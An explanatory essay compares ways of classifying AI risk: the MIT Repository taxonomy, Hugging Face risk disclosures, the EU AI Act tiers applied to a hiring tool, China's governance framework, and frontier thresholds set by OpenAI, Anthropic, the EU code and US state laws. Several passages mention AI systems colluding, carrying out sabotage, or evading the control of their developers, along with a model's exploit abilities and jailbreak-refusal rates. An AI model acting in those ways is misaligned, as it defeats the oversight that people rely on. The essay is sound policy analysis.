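New risks fit poorly into existing types. Slattery and colleagues started from two earlier taxonomies and based their domains on one of them, a 2022 list of six areas of risk from language models. Security attacks on AI systems, competition between developers and failures of the systems themselves did not fit well in any of the six, so the team added a seventh domain and some new subdomains.

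Rao and colleagues used both the Repository's taxonomy and a closely related six-area one, which lacks the extra domain, to sort risks that developers had described. With the Repository's taxonomy, 44% of the risks fell under discrimination and toxicity. With the six-area one, more than 62% fell under "representation and toxicity", because technical faults that had no category of their own ended up there. Anybody who read only the second figure would have thought developers were far more worried about bias than they were.

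The Repository's maintainers can add subdomains, and the total has grown from 23 at launch to 24. But they work from published frameworks, so someone has to notice a new risk and write about it first. Only 7% of the frameworks mention multi-agent risks, such as AI systems colluding or triggering one another's failures. The line between "before release" and "after release" is also getting harder to draw, since developers keep retraining and updating models already in use.

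Supporters of sorting by type usually reply that a list of types is a checklist, which people can rank afterwards. Slattery and colleagues suggest going through the 24 subdomains in design reviews. The frameworks they studied cover eight of them on average, and the most complete covers 20, so a company that adopted a typical framework would miss about two-thirds of the subdomains without knowing it. Experts have since rated all 24 for severity and likelihood in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Priority Risk View*. Ranking first is riskier, because people can't rank a risk that nobody has listed, and the finished ranking won't show that it is missing.

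This is a good answer to the complaint about priorities, although some headings are too broad to rank sensibly. "Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation" includes both a student's plagiarised essay and faked sexual images of a real person. People need to agree which of these they mean before they rate its severity. The answer works less well for new risks, since a checklist only reminds people of risks someone has already thought of.

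### What developers and researchers leave out

Rao and colleagues provide the best test of whether people do forget risks. They studied Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, usually with a "model card" that describes what the model does and where it may fail. In July 2024 the site had 461,181 model cards, of which 64,116 (14%) had a section on risks. Removing copies and merging similar entries left 2,863 distinct risks.

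They then compared how often developers mentioned each domain with its share of the 967 risks in the Repository at the time and its share of 869 cases in the AI Incident Database, which collects harms and failures reported in the news. The table shows the domains for which they give figures from all three sources.

| Domain | Developers | Researchers | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
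| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about bias and technical failures, which made up 44% and 37% of their mentions. Together, these problems account for about half of the recorded incidents. But developers almost ignored misuse, even though fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of incidents, including deepfake videos used to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. One developer did warn that a video model "outputs realistic faces", but this gives readers little idea of what could go wrong or what to do about it.

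Rao and colleagues say that researchers also overlook misuse and misinformation. The gap is large for misinformation (6% against 13%) but much smaller for misuse (17% against 22%), where "overlook" seems too strong.

The incident figures are not a perfect standard either. Journalists are more likely to report a deepfake scam than a slow decline in the quality of jobs, so the 4% for socioeconomic harm doesn't show that researchers worry about it too much. Rao and colleagues call that concern forward-looking. A low share of incidents can also mean that a harm, such as a bioweapon attack, has not happened yet.

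The finding about developers supports the case for a checklist, since someone working through the Repository's headings would have seen fraud listed. But Hugging Face's template already has a section for developers to describe risks, and 52,983 of the 64,116 risk sections still contained only the template's own text. Named headings might prompt better answers than an open question, but only if someone with authority over the release rejects blank answers.

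## How the EU AI Act and China's framework combine the two

Unlike Hugging Face's template, a government can penalise a company that ignores its risks, but it must first decide which companies owe which duties. The European Union and China both use type and severity to do this. The EU's AI Act lists uses of AI and assigns a level of risk to each, while China's AI Safety Governance Framework sorts risks by type and then grades them.

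### The EU's four tiers

The Act divides AI systems into four groups, with stricter rules for the groups that lawmakers considered riskier. It bans a short list of practices, including manipulation that causes significant harm, some kinds of social scoring, and software that infers people's emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies may sell systems in the next group, high-risk systems, only after meeting several requirements, including those on data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy.

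The Act sets lighter transparency duties for some other systems. Chatbot developers must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must normally disclose that it is artificial. Everything else, such as spam filters and most video games, carries almost no duties.

Commentators usually call these tiers unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. Of these names, the Act's rules use only "high-risk" as a legal category. General-purpose models with systemic risk, as the EU defines it, have separate rules.

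A system can become high-risk in two ways. The first is by being a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, or a regulated product itself, such as some medical software, but only if EU law requires an outside body to check the product before it goes on sale. The second is by having a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

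Software sold for calculating insulin doses would probably be high-risk under the product route, because EU law treats it as a medical device. A general chatbot can also recommend a wrong dose, but it probably would not be high-risk under this route as long as its developer doesn't market it for medical use.

### A hiring tool goes through the test

Suppose a supermarket chain gets 3,000 applications for 40 jobs. It buys a tool that scores every CV out of 100 and shows recruiters only the top 200.

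The supplier first has to check whether the tool counts as an AI system. The scoring tool does, because it infers each score from patterns in past hiring decisions. A filter that only applies a recruiter's rule, such as rejecting everyone without a driving licence, probably doesn't.

The supplier next checks whether the tool is banned. Scoring CVs is not a banned practice, but if the tool also analysed video interviews to judge how nervous applicants were, it would probably fall under the ban on inferring emotions at work. Product law doesn't cover the tool, since a CV score is not part of a regulated product such as a lift or a medical device.

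Annex III covers the tool. Its employment section lists systems for recruiting or selecting people, including those that filter applications and evaluate candidates. The tool is therefore high-risk unless the exception in Article 6(3) applies.

That exception covers listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because they do not materially influence a decision. The system must do at least one of the following: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or prepare material for an assessment.

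The exception never applies to a system that profiles people. In EU law, profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their performance at work. Scoring applicants is profiling, so the supermarket's tool is high-risk even if the supplier proves that the scores are accurate.

Other hiring tools would fare differently.

| Tool | Likely result | Reason |
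|---|---|---|
| Removes duplicate applications | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Polishes a rejection letter that a recruiter wrote | Exempt | Improves finished human work |
| Checks last year's decisions for departures from the usual pattern | Exempt if a person reviews the findings | Detects patterns in past decisions |
| Translates CVs for recruiters | Exempt | Preparatory task |
| Scores or ranks applicants | High-risk | Profiling |

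One supplier could build all five tools on the same language model. If the supplier considers a listed tool exempt, it must document its reasons before putting the tool on the market.

The supermarket can also change a tool's classification by using it differently. If a recruiter pastes the 3,000 CVs into a general chatbot and tells it to choose the best 200, the supermarket has given the chatbot a new, high-risk purpose. Under Article 25, the supermarket could then have the duties of a provider, which are much heavier than those of a business that uses a tool as its supplier intended.

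The high-risk duties do not apply yet. Those for Annex III uses were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, came into force six days earlier and postponed them, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including the hiring tool, and on 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under product law.

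### Named for risk, filled by use

Classifying the hiring tool under this test doesn't require estimating how many good applicants it would reject or how much a rejection would hurt them. The tool is in the same tier whether a bakery uses it to choose between 12 applicants or a job platform runs it on 12 million. That tier also includes AI safety components in a city's gas supply, where a failure could kill people.

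The EU AI Act's tiers are named like a severity scale, but a system's tier depends mostly on what it is used for. Some provisions do mention severity. The ban on manipulation requires significant harm, and Article 6(3) refers to a significant risk.

The two versions of the insulin advice show how far these tiers can depart from a ranking by severity. A general chatbot that could contribute to a child's death would probably face only transparency duties, while a tool that keeps somebody from getting a job interview faces the full set of high-risk requirements.

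### What Ebers thinks is missing

Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that rules should get stricter as risks rise. But he argues that important parts of the EU AI Act do not work this way, which leads to too much regulation in some areas and too little in others.

Ebers objects that the Act has no separate step for weighing a system's risks against its benefits. EU medical device law does, so a manufacturer may sell a device whose workings are opaque if its benefits to patients outweigh the risk. Ebers notes that some opaque systems are more accurate than transparent ones. It is unclear whether the AI Act allows the same trade-off, even though both laws can apply to the same device.

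The hiring tool raises a similar problem. Suppose recruiters overlook 30% of the best applicants and the tool overlooks 20%. The tool would be an improvement, but it would be in the same tier if it overlooked 50%. This is a smaller problem for high-risk systems than for banned ones, because a company can still sell a high-risk system once it has done the paperwork. Even so, the cost of compliance could keep a small supplier's useful tool off the market.

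Ebers also criticises the evidence behind the lists. The European Commission relied heavily on public consultations, which included closed questions with suggested answers, and acknowledged that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. Parliament and the member states added more bans and high-risk uses during negotiations, with little or no justification. He concludes that the categories are a political compromise and largely arbitrary.

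Lawmakers never published an explanation of how they chose the eight areas, so nobody can check whether a use left off the list is less dangerous than those on it. Still, "arbitrary" seems too strong for the hiring category, since unfair selection would clearly harm people.

The Act's categories are also closed and fixed in advance, so a supplier looks up its system on a list instead of assessing the risk in a particular case. The Act requires a risk management system only for systems already classified as high-risk, so a company whose system is not on the list has no duty to carry out the assessment that might reveal a serious danger. Ebers gives the example of health software that does not legally count as a medical device but can still harm patients, which is much the same problem as the insulin chatbot.

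Some of his other examples of missing dangers are less persuasive. He points out that the Act leaves out autonomous weapons and most rules for self-driving vehicles, but member states are largely responsible for military matters, and vehicles have their own safety laws. These gaps therefore do not show that lawmakers thought the risks were low.

Ebers doubts that a risk-based law can protect fundamental rights, because an action either violates a right or doesn't, and violations cannot simply be ranked from trivial to serious. If he is right, that is a reason to keep the list for rights such as equal treatment in hiring, because assessing every hiring tool individually would require the ranking he thinks is impossible.

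The study also has a sponsor with an interest in the outcome, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association for technology companies. In publicising the study, CCIA states that it "commissioned this independent report" (*AI Act Lacks Genuine Risk-Based Approach, Reveals New Study With Concrete Fixes*, 2024). Ebers acknowledges the association's support and presents the views as his own.

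This affected which of his arguments became widely known. In its press release, CCIA warns of overregulation and higher compliance costs but leaves out his finding that the Act regulates some areas too little. That doesn't make his arguments wrong, and readers can check most of them against the Act.

### Scoring the scenario

If fixed lists are the problem, one remedy is to assess each system in the circumstances where people will use it. *AI Risk Assessment*, by Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, proposes a method that keeps the four tiers but allows the same system to be in different ones depending on the scenario. The paper is based on drafts of the Act, and some of the provisions it discusses have since changed, but the method would also work with the final version.

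It comes from climate research. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate science, breaks risk down into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Later researchers added response, meaning the protections already in place. In the supermarket's case, the analysis might look like this:

- **Hazard:** the tool learned from ten years of hiring decisions that favoured young men.
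- **Exposure:** 3,000 applicants, and their right to equal treatment.
- **Vulnerability:** many applicants have been out of work for a long time and live in a town with few other employers.
- **Response:** a recruiter rereads a sample of the rejected CVs, and discrimination law gives applicants some protection.

These factors can make one another worse. Biased data does more damage if the tool is also opaque, because recruiters are less likely to notice the bias. Novelli and colleagues criticise the Act for treating such factors separately. The risk would be much lower if a law firm used the same tool only to decide the order in which partners read the applications, because the partners would still read all of them.

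The analyst next places the scenario in a grid with five levels of severity and five bands of likelihood. A moderate harm counts as minimal risk if its likelihood is below 20%, limited risk from 20% to 40%, and high risk above that. So the supermarket's tool could be high-risk and the law firm's minimal-risk.

The grid has a serious weakness at the other end of the severity scale. A harm in the worst class, "major", counts as only limited risk if its likelihood is below 20%, so a 0.1% chance of killing a million people would be in a lower tier than a 70% chance of light harm. Novelli and colleagues accept that others might fill in the cells differently. Anyone worried about rare disasters would have to put unlikely major harms in a higher tier.

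### When one judgement leads to a ban

The last step is to test whether the tier's rules are proportionate, using a simplified formula from the legal theorist Robert Alexy:

weight = (I × Wx) ÷ (C × Wy)

Here, I is how much the tier's rules interfere with the system's benefits, scored 16 for a ban, 4 for the high-risk tier, 2 for limited risk and 1 for minimal risk. C is the importance of protecting the threatened value in this scenario, scored 16 for major, 4 for severe, 2 for moderate and 1 for light. Wx and Wy are the general importance of the two competing values. Novelli and colleagues suggest that a result from 1 to 4 is proportionate. A higher result means the rules are too strict, and a lower one means they are too lenient.

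Their own example is the ban, in the draft they used, on software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They give public safety and the principle of criminal culpability a general importance of 4 each, and set C at 4. The result is (16 × 4) ÷ (4 × 4), or 4, so the ban just passes. If C were 2, the result would be 8 and the ban would be too strict.

For the hiring tool, suppose efficient hiring has a general importance of 2 and equal treatment has 4.

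| Importance of protecting equal treatment here | Result for the high-risk tier | Result for a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate (C = 2) | 1 | 4 |
| Severe (C = 4) | 0.5 | 2 |

In the moderate case, both the ban and the high-risk tier pass, and Alexy's preference for the less intrusive of two suitable measures would favour the high-risk tier. In the severe case, only the ban passes, so a product that would otherwise be legal would be taken off the market if one analyst wrote "severe" instead of "moderate".

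Novelli and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can assign binding numbers to fundamental rights in advance, and they offer the formula as an aid to decisions. Using it requires people to state their assumptions, which the Act's drafters mostly failed to do. But it also moves the political judgement that Ebers complains about into the choice of numbers, where fewer people will notice it.

### Why lawmakers use lists

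A list's main advantage is that people can tell in advance what the law requires of them. A supplier with three employees can read Annex III in a few minutes and see that scoring job applicants is on it. Under a scenario method, the supplier would need separate analyses for the supermarket and the law firm, and another whenever either changed how it used the tool. A regulator would have to check every analysis, and the supplier would have a financial reason to describe each scenario as mild.

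Novelli and colleagues largely concede this point. They write that broad categories make systems easier to approve and monitor. They see three uses for their method: judging whether a listed system poses a significant risk, managing risk inside a company, and moving systems between tiers by scenario, which they consider the least practicable. They expect more detailed assessment to discourage some investment at first but bring savings later, as fewer harmless systems end up in strict tiers. They suggest that EU institutions make assessment easier by specifying the main risk factors for each area of use.

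Article 6(3) already allows some judgement in individual cases. It is most useful for tools that play a minor part in a decision, such as the one that removes duplicate applications. It doesn't help the law firm, because the rule on profiling makes its ranking tool high-risk even if the partners read every CV. This is the clearest case where Ebers is right about overregulation, although the rule stops suppliers from claiming that recruiters will ignore a ranking they paid for.

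Article 7 also lets the Commission change the list. It may add a use that poses at least as great a risk as those already listed. Among other criteria, it must consider how intense the harm could be, how many people it could affect, whether it has already happened and whether it is reversible, as well as the size and likelihood of the benefits. The Act therefore includes some of the weighing that Ebers wants, though he would make benefits a separate test. The Commission may remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, if overall protection does not fall.

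The EU assesses severity for a whole category of use at once. Officials make the difficult comparison, and companies then only need to recognise which category they are in. This spares thousands of suppliers from each making the same judgement, probably badly. The drawback is that the system depends on how quickly officials update the list. The Commission can add uses only within the eight existing areas, so a dangerous use outside them would need new legislation.

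### China's three types and five levels

China's framework began as a list of risk types without severity levels. *China releases AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), by the law firm DLA Piper, contrasts the first version with the EU's four levels because it categorised risks without setting requirements for each level. On 15 September 2025, TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, released version 2.0, which adds grades.

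Version 2.0 of China's framework has three types of risk, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards. Inherent risks, such as flawed algorithms or poor data, come from the technology itself. Application risks, such as deepfake scams, come from its use. Derivative risks are the wider effects of mass adoption, including lost jobs, energy consumption and damage to education.

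The Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reports that the first version already had all three types, whereas SESEC counts derivative risks as new. The difference is mostly in the headings. DLA Piper's summary of the first version includes wider social effects, and lists the risk of AI becoming uncontrollable under "ethical risks", next to discrimination.

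The hiring tool shows that the types still overlap. Biased training data is an inherent risk, but SESEC lists the amplification of bias as a derivative one. A tool that learns an employer's old prejudices and spreads them to thousands of other employers would pose both types of risk.

The framework then grades risks at five levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The level depends on the application scenario, the system's level of intelligence, and how widely it is used. The scenario factor serves much the same purpose as the EU's list of uses. Annex III leaves out scale, which matters because a flaw in a tool with 12 million applicants will probably harm more people than the same flaw in a bakery's tool.

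Level of intelligence is a poorer guide to severity. A simple program that opens a dam's gates could kill far more people than a very capable one that writes poems. The factor makes more sense as a measure of how far a system can act without human direction, or how much it could help someone with bad intentions.

The factors can also conflict, so graders need a rule for combining them. Without one, two companies could give the same system different levels and both claim to have followed the framework.

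### From framework to standard

The framework is not binding. The official announcement, which Geopolitechs translates, calls it a "technical document" of the standards committee TC260, drawn up under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The framework can still matter, because Chinese regulators and companies pay attention to the committee's work. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, describes TC260 as China's most influential AI standards body and treats the framework as evidence of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks.

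The main attempt to put the grading into practice is a draft national standard on classifying and grading the security of AI applications. In its account of the framework, SESEC said this standard would support the new grades and reported that TC260 was inviting experts to help write it. The committee published the draft for comment on 15 July 2026, according to China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification*.

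China Briefing gives the deadline for comments as 13 September 2027, and so does Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method for Cybersecurity Technology*, an entry in a database of technology rules. That would allow an unusually long 14 months. The year could be a mistake for 2026, since 13 September 2026 was exactly 60 days after publication. Either way, the standard for the grades is not yet finished, so there is no record of how well they work.

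### One model in three settings

Suppose one supplier provides the same language model to three customers. A bakery uses it to rank 12 applicants, a job platform uses it to rank 12 million, and a national retailer uses it to answer shoppers' questions. The model's level of intelligence is the same in all three cases, so under China's framework the risk grade would depend on scenario and scale.

| Setting | EU tier | Scenario and scale in China's framework |
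|---|---|---|
| Bakery ranks 12 applicants | High-risk | Hiring, tiny scale |
| Job platform ranks 12 million applicants | High-risk | Hiring, very large scale |
| Retailer answers shoppers' questions | Transparency duties | Customer service, very large scale |

The EU treats the bakery and the job platform alike and puts the retailer in a lower tier. Under China's three factors, graders have a reason to separate the bakery from the job platform. They could then rank the retailer's chatbot above or below the bakery's tool, depending on how much weight they give to scale, which the factors alone do not settle.

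China's framework labels each risk separately by type and by level, much as supporters of sorting by type recommend. Under the EU AI Act, a system's use largely determines its tier, so a company has less to work out but learns little about how its system compares with others in the same tier.

A supplier that sells only to bakeries would probably prefer a scheme that considers scale, but an applicant whom a bakery wrongly rejects would have reason to prefer the EU's scheme, because missing out on the job harms them just as much when only 11 other people applied.

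## Severity thresholds for the most capable models

The company that supplied one model to the bakery, the job platform and the retailer may have thousands of other customers, and it can't rate the model by uses it doesn't know about. Rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, therefore mostly start from the worst that someone could do with a model or that the model could do unprompted. These rules cover a few types of risk that could end in disaster and set one or more thresholds within each type. Crossing a threshold triggers a duty, such as to tighten security or delay release.

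The scenario tiers in the Oxford memo also sort by type first and severity second. In the rules for frontier models, severity also helps determine which types are listed.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI applied the thresholds in version 2, from April 2025, to its models in 2026.

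OpenAI tracks a type of risk closely only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path from the AI capability to severe harm, and a way to measure the capability. The harm must be severe by OpenAI's definition. It must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be immediate or have no feasible remedy. Three types of risk meet all five criteria, and each has two levels.

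| Type | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps people with basic technical training create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work of making a threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
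| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

In OpenAI's framework, High means that a model significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical means that it may create a new kind of danger. OpenAI may release a High model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends what to do, senior management can reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

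### Astra reaches Critical

OpenAI first had to use the upper level in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed the model at that level.

Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but some of those flaws might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better than OpenAI's previous model and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Benchmarks alone were not conclusive, so experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built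 an attack that could run commands on a user's computer if the user merely opened a web page. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks and held back larger training runs until 28 August, while smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. OpenAI then judged the safeguards good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to bypass its cyber restrictions, up from 59% for its predecessor. At first, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

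OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, measured the model, and decided that the remaining risk was acceptable. It describes Astra's safeguards at some length but doesn't set out a general Critical standard that an outsider could check them against. The label did slow the model down, whereas labels in risk registers usually have less effect.

### Anthropic's thresholds without fixed levels

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used to have a rising scale of "AI Safety Levels", each with its own list of controls. It rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as version 3.0 in February 2026, and the policy has been at version 3.4 since 8 July. Anthropic still uses the levels as names for safeguards already in place. It found lists of controls too rigid for future models, and now asks what a developer would have to argue to show that a model is safe.

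Four thresholds trigger that argument. The first covers models that significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. The second covers models that could replace the world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop new chemical or biological weapons, with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. The third covers AI systems with enough access and independence to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. The fourth covers systems that fully automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself.

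Anthropic calls the first two thresholds in its assessments CB-1 and CB-2. It treats Claude Opus 5.5, a model from September 2026, as past CB-1 but not CB-2. At CB-1, the company promises to maintain protections that include filters on dangerous questions and answers, checks on users who get exemptions, and security against theft of the model. At CB-2, it would cover more uses with protections at least as strong, and advise governments on detecting the most worrying routes to an attack.

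These are Anthropic's plans for itself. A separate column sets out what the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations if other developers don't. It reasons that if one developer pauses and the rest carry on, the least careful companies will determine how fast the technology develops, which is similar to the problem in the blackout caused by competition. Anthropic still promises to delay a model that crosses the research threshold in some circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model.

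*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, favours honesty about these limits over promises that a company won't keep. But it warns that other companies could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that the new public reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

### The European code and two state laws

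The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk (large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models). Its safety chapter names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks.

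Under the EU's code of practice, developers define tiers for each risk in advance. The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, though developers may add other measures, such as estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, so that the developer has already decided which further capabilities would concern it. Each developer also writes its own criteria for using the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and these must include a margin for error. Two companies could therefore follow the code and set different thresholds. EU law sets the tier of a hiring tool, but for these models the EU specifies little more than which risks developers must cover.

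California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or the equivalent of murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

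New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 used the term "critical harm" and required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Lawmakers later rewrote the act, modeled on California's law, with the same term and threshold of more than 50 people. Either threshold is a judgment, since nothing about AI models makes 50 or 100 the correct number.

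| Rules | How bad the harm must be | Types covered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Anthropic | No general figure; threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research |
| EU code | No figure; large-scale effects | Weapons of mass harm; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation |
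| California and New York | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Weapons of mass harm; cyberattacks and serious crimes without human oversight; evading control |

All of these combine a standard of severity with a list of types, but only OpenAI and the two states set a general numerical threshold for severity. These thresholds differ widely. If an AI model gave expert help with a chemical attack that killed 60 people, California would count it as a catastrophe, but the death toll would fall well short of OpenAI's threshold for "severe harm". Anthropic uses its own definition of "catastrophic" and addresses the statutory definition in separate documents.

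### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

OpenAI's levels and most of Anthropic's thresholds describe what a model can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls these capability thresholds. A risk threshold limits the risk itself. For instance, it could bar a model from raising the chance of criminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

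The difference matters because capability is only one part of risk. In November 2026, OpenAI also rated GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, as Critical. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the model helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Only vetted customers can use GPT-6 Cyber. Astra has the same rating and is available to many more people, but it has stricter limits on cyber work.

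Suppose 100 vetted customers use one Critical model, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of using it for an attack that costs $10 billion. Another Critical model has 100 million users, but because its safeguards are good, each user's yearly chance of carrying out such an attack is one in 10 billion.

| | Vetted customers | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 | 100 million |
| Yearly chance of an attack, per user | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000,000 |
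| Yearly chance of an attack, in total | About 0.01% | About 1% |
| Expected yearly loss | $1 million | $100 million |

A 0.1% limit on the yearly chance of such an attack would allow the first release and forbid the second. A capability threshold can't distinguish between the two releases, because both models can do the same things.

Risk thresholds are therefore more principled than capability thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues argue, but they are harder to apply reliably. The result depends on the one-in-10-billion figure, which nobody knows. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that decision to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds day to day. If the estimates improve, companies could use risk thresholds more directly. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should ultimately set the risk thresholds, much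 as the Oxford memo leaves decisions about acceptable risk to governments and the public.

Both companies have moved some way towards judging risk directly. Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months on the risk that remains after safeguards and whether the benefits justify it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company now uses safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and again before public release. This lets reviewers consider access and safeguards as well as capability. But without a published limit on acceptable risk, a well-argued case can still support whatever conclusion management wants.

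### Equal labels, unequal harm

A "Critical" cybersecurity risk can be smaller than a "High" biological risk, though readers will probably assume it is larger. Suppose a High biological model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 5,000 people by one percentage point, while a Critical cyber model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 2,000 by half a percentage point. The biological model adds 50 expected deaths a year, and the cyber model adds 10.

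High and Critical also mean different things across the categories in OpenAI's own table. OpenAI warns of millions of deaths from Critical biological capability, but it gives no death toll for Critical self-improvement and warns that new risks could appear faster than people can find and control them. A High rating in biology requires safeguards against misuse before release, while a High rating in self-improvement requires only tighter security. Even within the biological and chemical category, OpenAI concentrates its tests on biological threats because they could be more severe.

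Anthropic's two weapons thresholds raise a similar problem. A model must be more capable to reach CB-2 than CB-1, and the weapons could be worse. But CB-2 concerns the few teams with millions of dollars and trained scientists, while CB-1 concerns the many people with a basic technical education. Which threshold adds more expected harm when crossed depends on how many in each group would try to make such weapons.

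The defence of using the same label for three types of risk is that the label is meant as a trigger, not a ranking. It determines what a company must have in place before the next step, which doesn't require comparing a pandemic with a cyberattack. The shared label does no harm if everyone reads it this way.

The labels cause problems when a manager uses them to divide a budget or a journalist uses them to compare companies. Anthropic acknowledged part of the problem in 2025, when it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had models at the current one. The company explained in its policy's list of changes that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

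### Measuring whether a model has crossed

A threshold works only if someone can tell when a model has crossed it. Kasirzadeh's *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) identifies six measurement challenges in these company frameworks and proposes policies to make the frameworks more valid and reliable. A valid test measures what it is supposed to measure, and a reliable one gives much the same result when someone else repeats it.

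The companies' own documents since then support her concern. Astra's perfect score is doubtful because test material may have leaked, and a test on which a model scores 100% can't measure how much further its ability goes. Reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that some of its tests left out basic techniques, such as giving a model several attempts, and so could understate the model's ability.

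The research threshold has been the hardest to define. Anthropic considers it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. Version 3.0 did not make clear whether "double" referred to progress or to researchers' productivity, so version 3.1 specified progress. In the current text's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and three times as much efficiency, which multiply to ninefold progress. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, bringing 81-fold progress (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold.

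Version 3.4 then addressed a case in which AI speeds up research enormously but other factors slow it down by as much, so the overall pace of progress stays the same. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because the trend might continue. This choice is defensible, but it means a model could do a very large share of the research without crossing the threshold. OpenAI's Critical level for the same type of risk requires roughly a fivefold speed-up compared with 2024, so one company could declare its top threshold crossed while the other, with an equally capable model, did not.

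In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the earlier version of this threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Acting before the measurement is certain, as OpenAI also did with Astra in August, is probably the best available answer, but it works only if the company is willing to accept the consequences of false alarms.

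### Harms that receive no level

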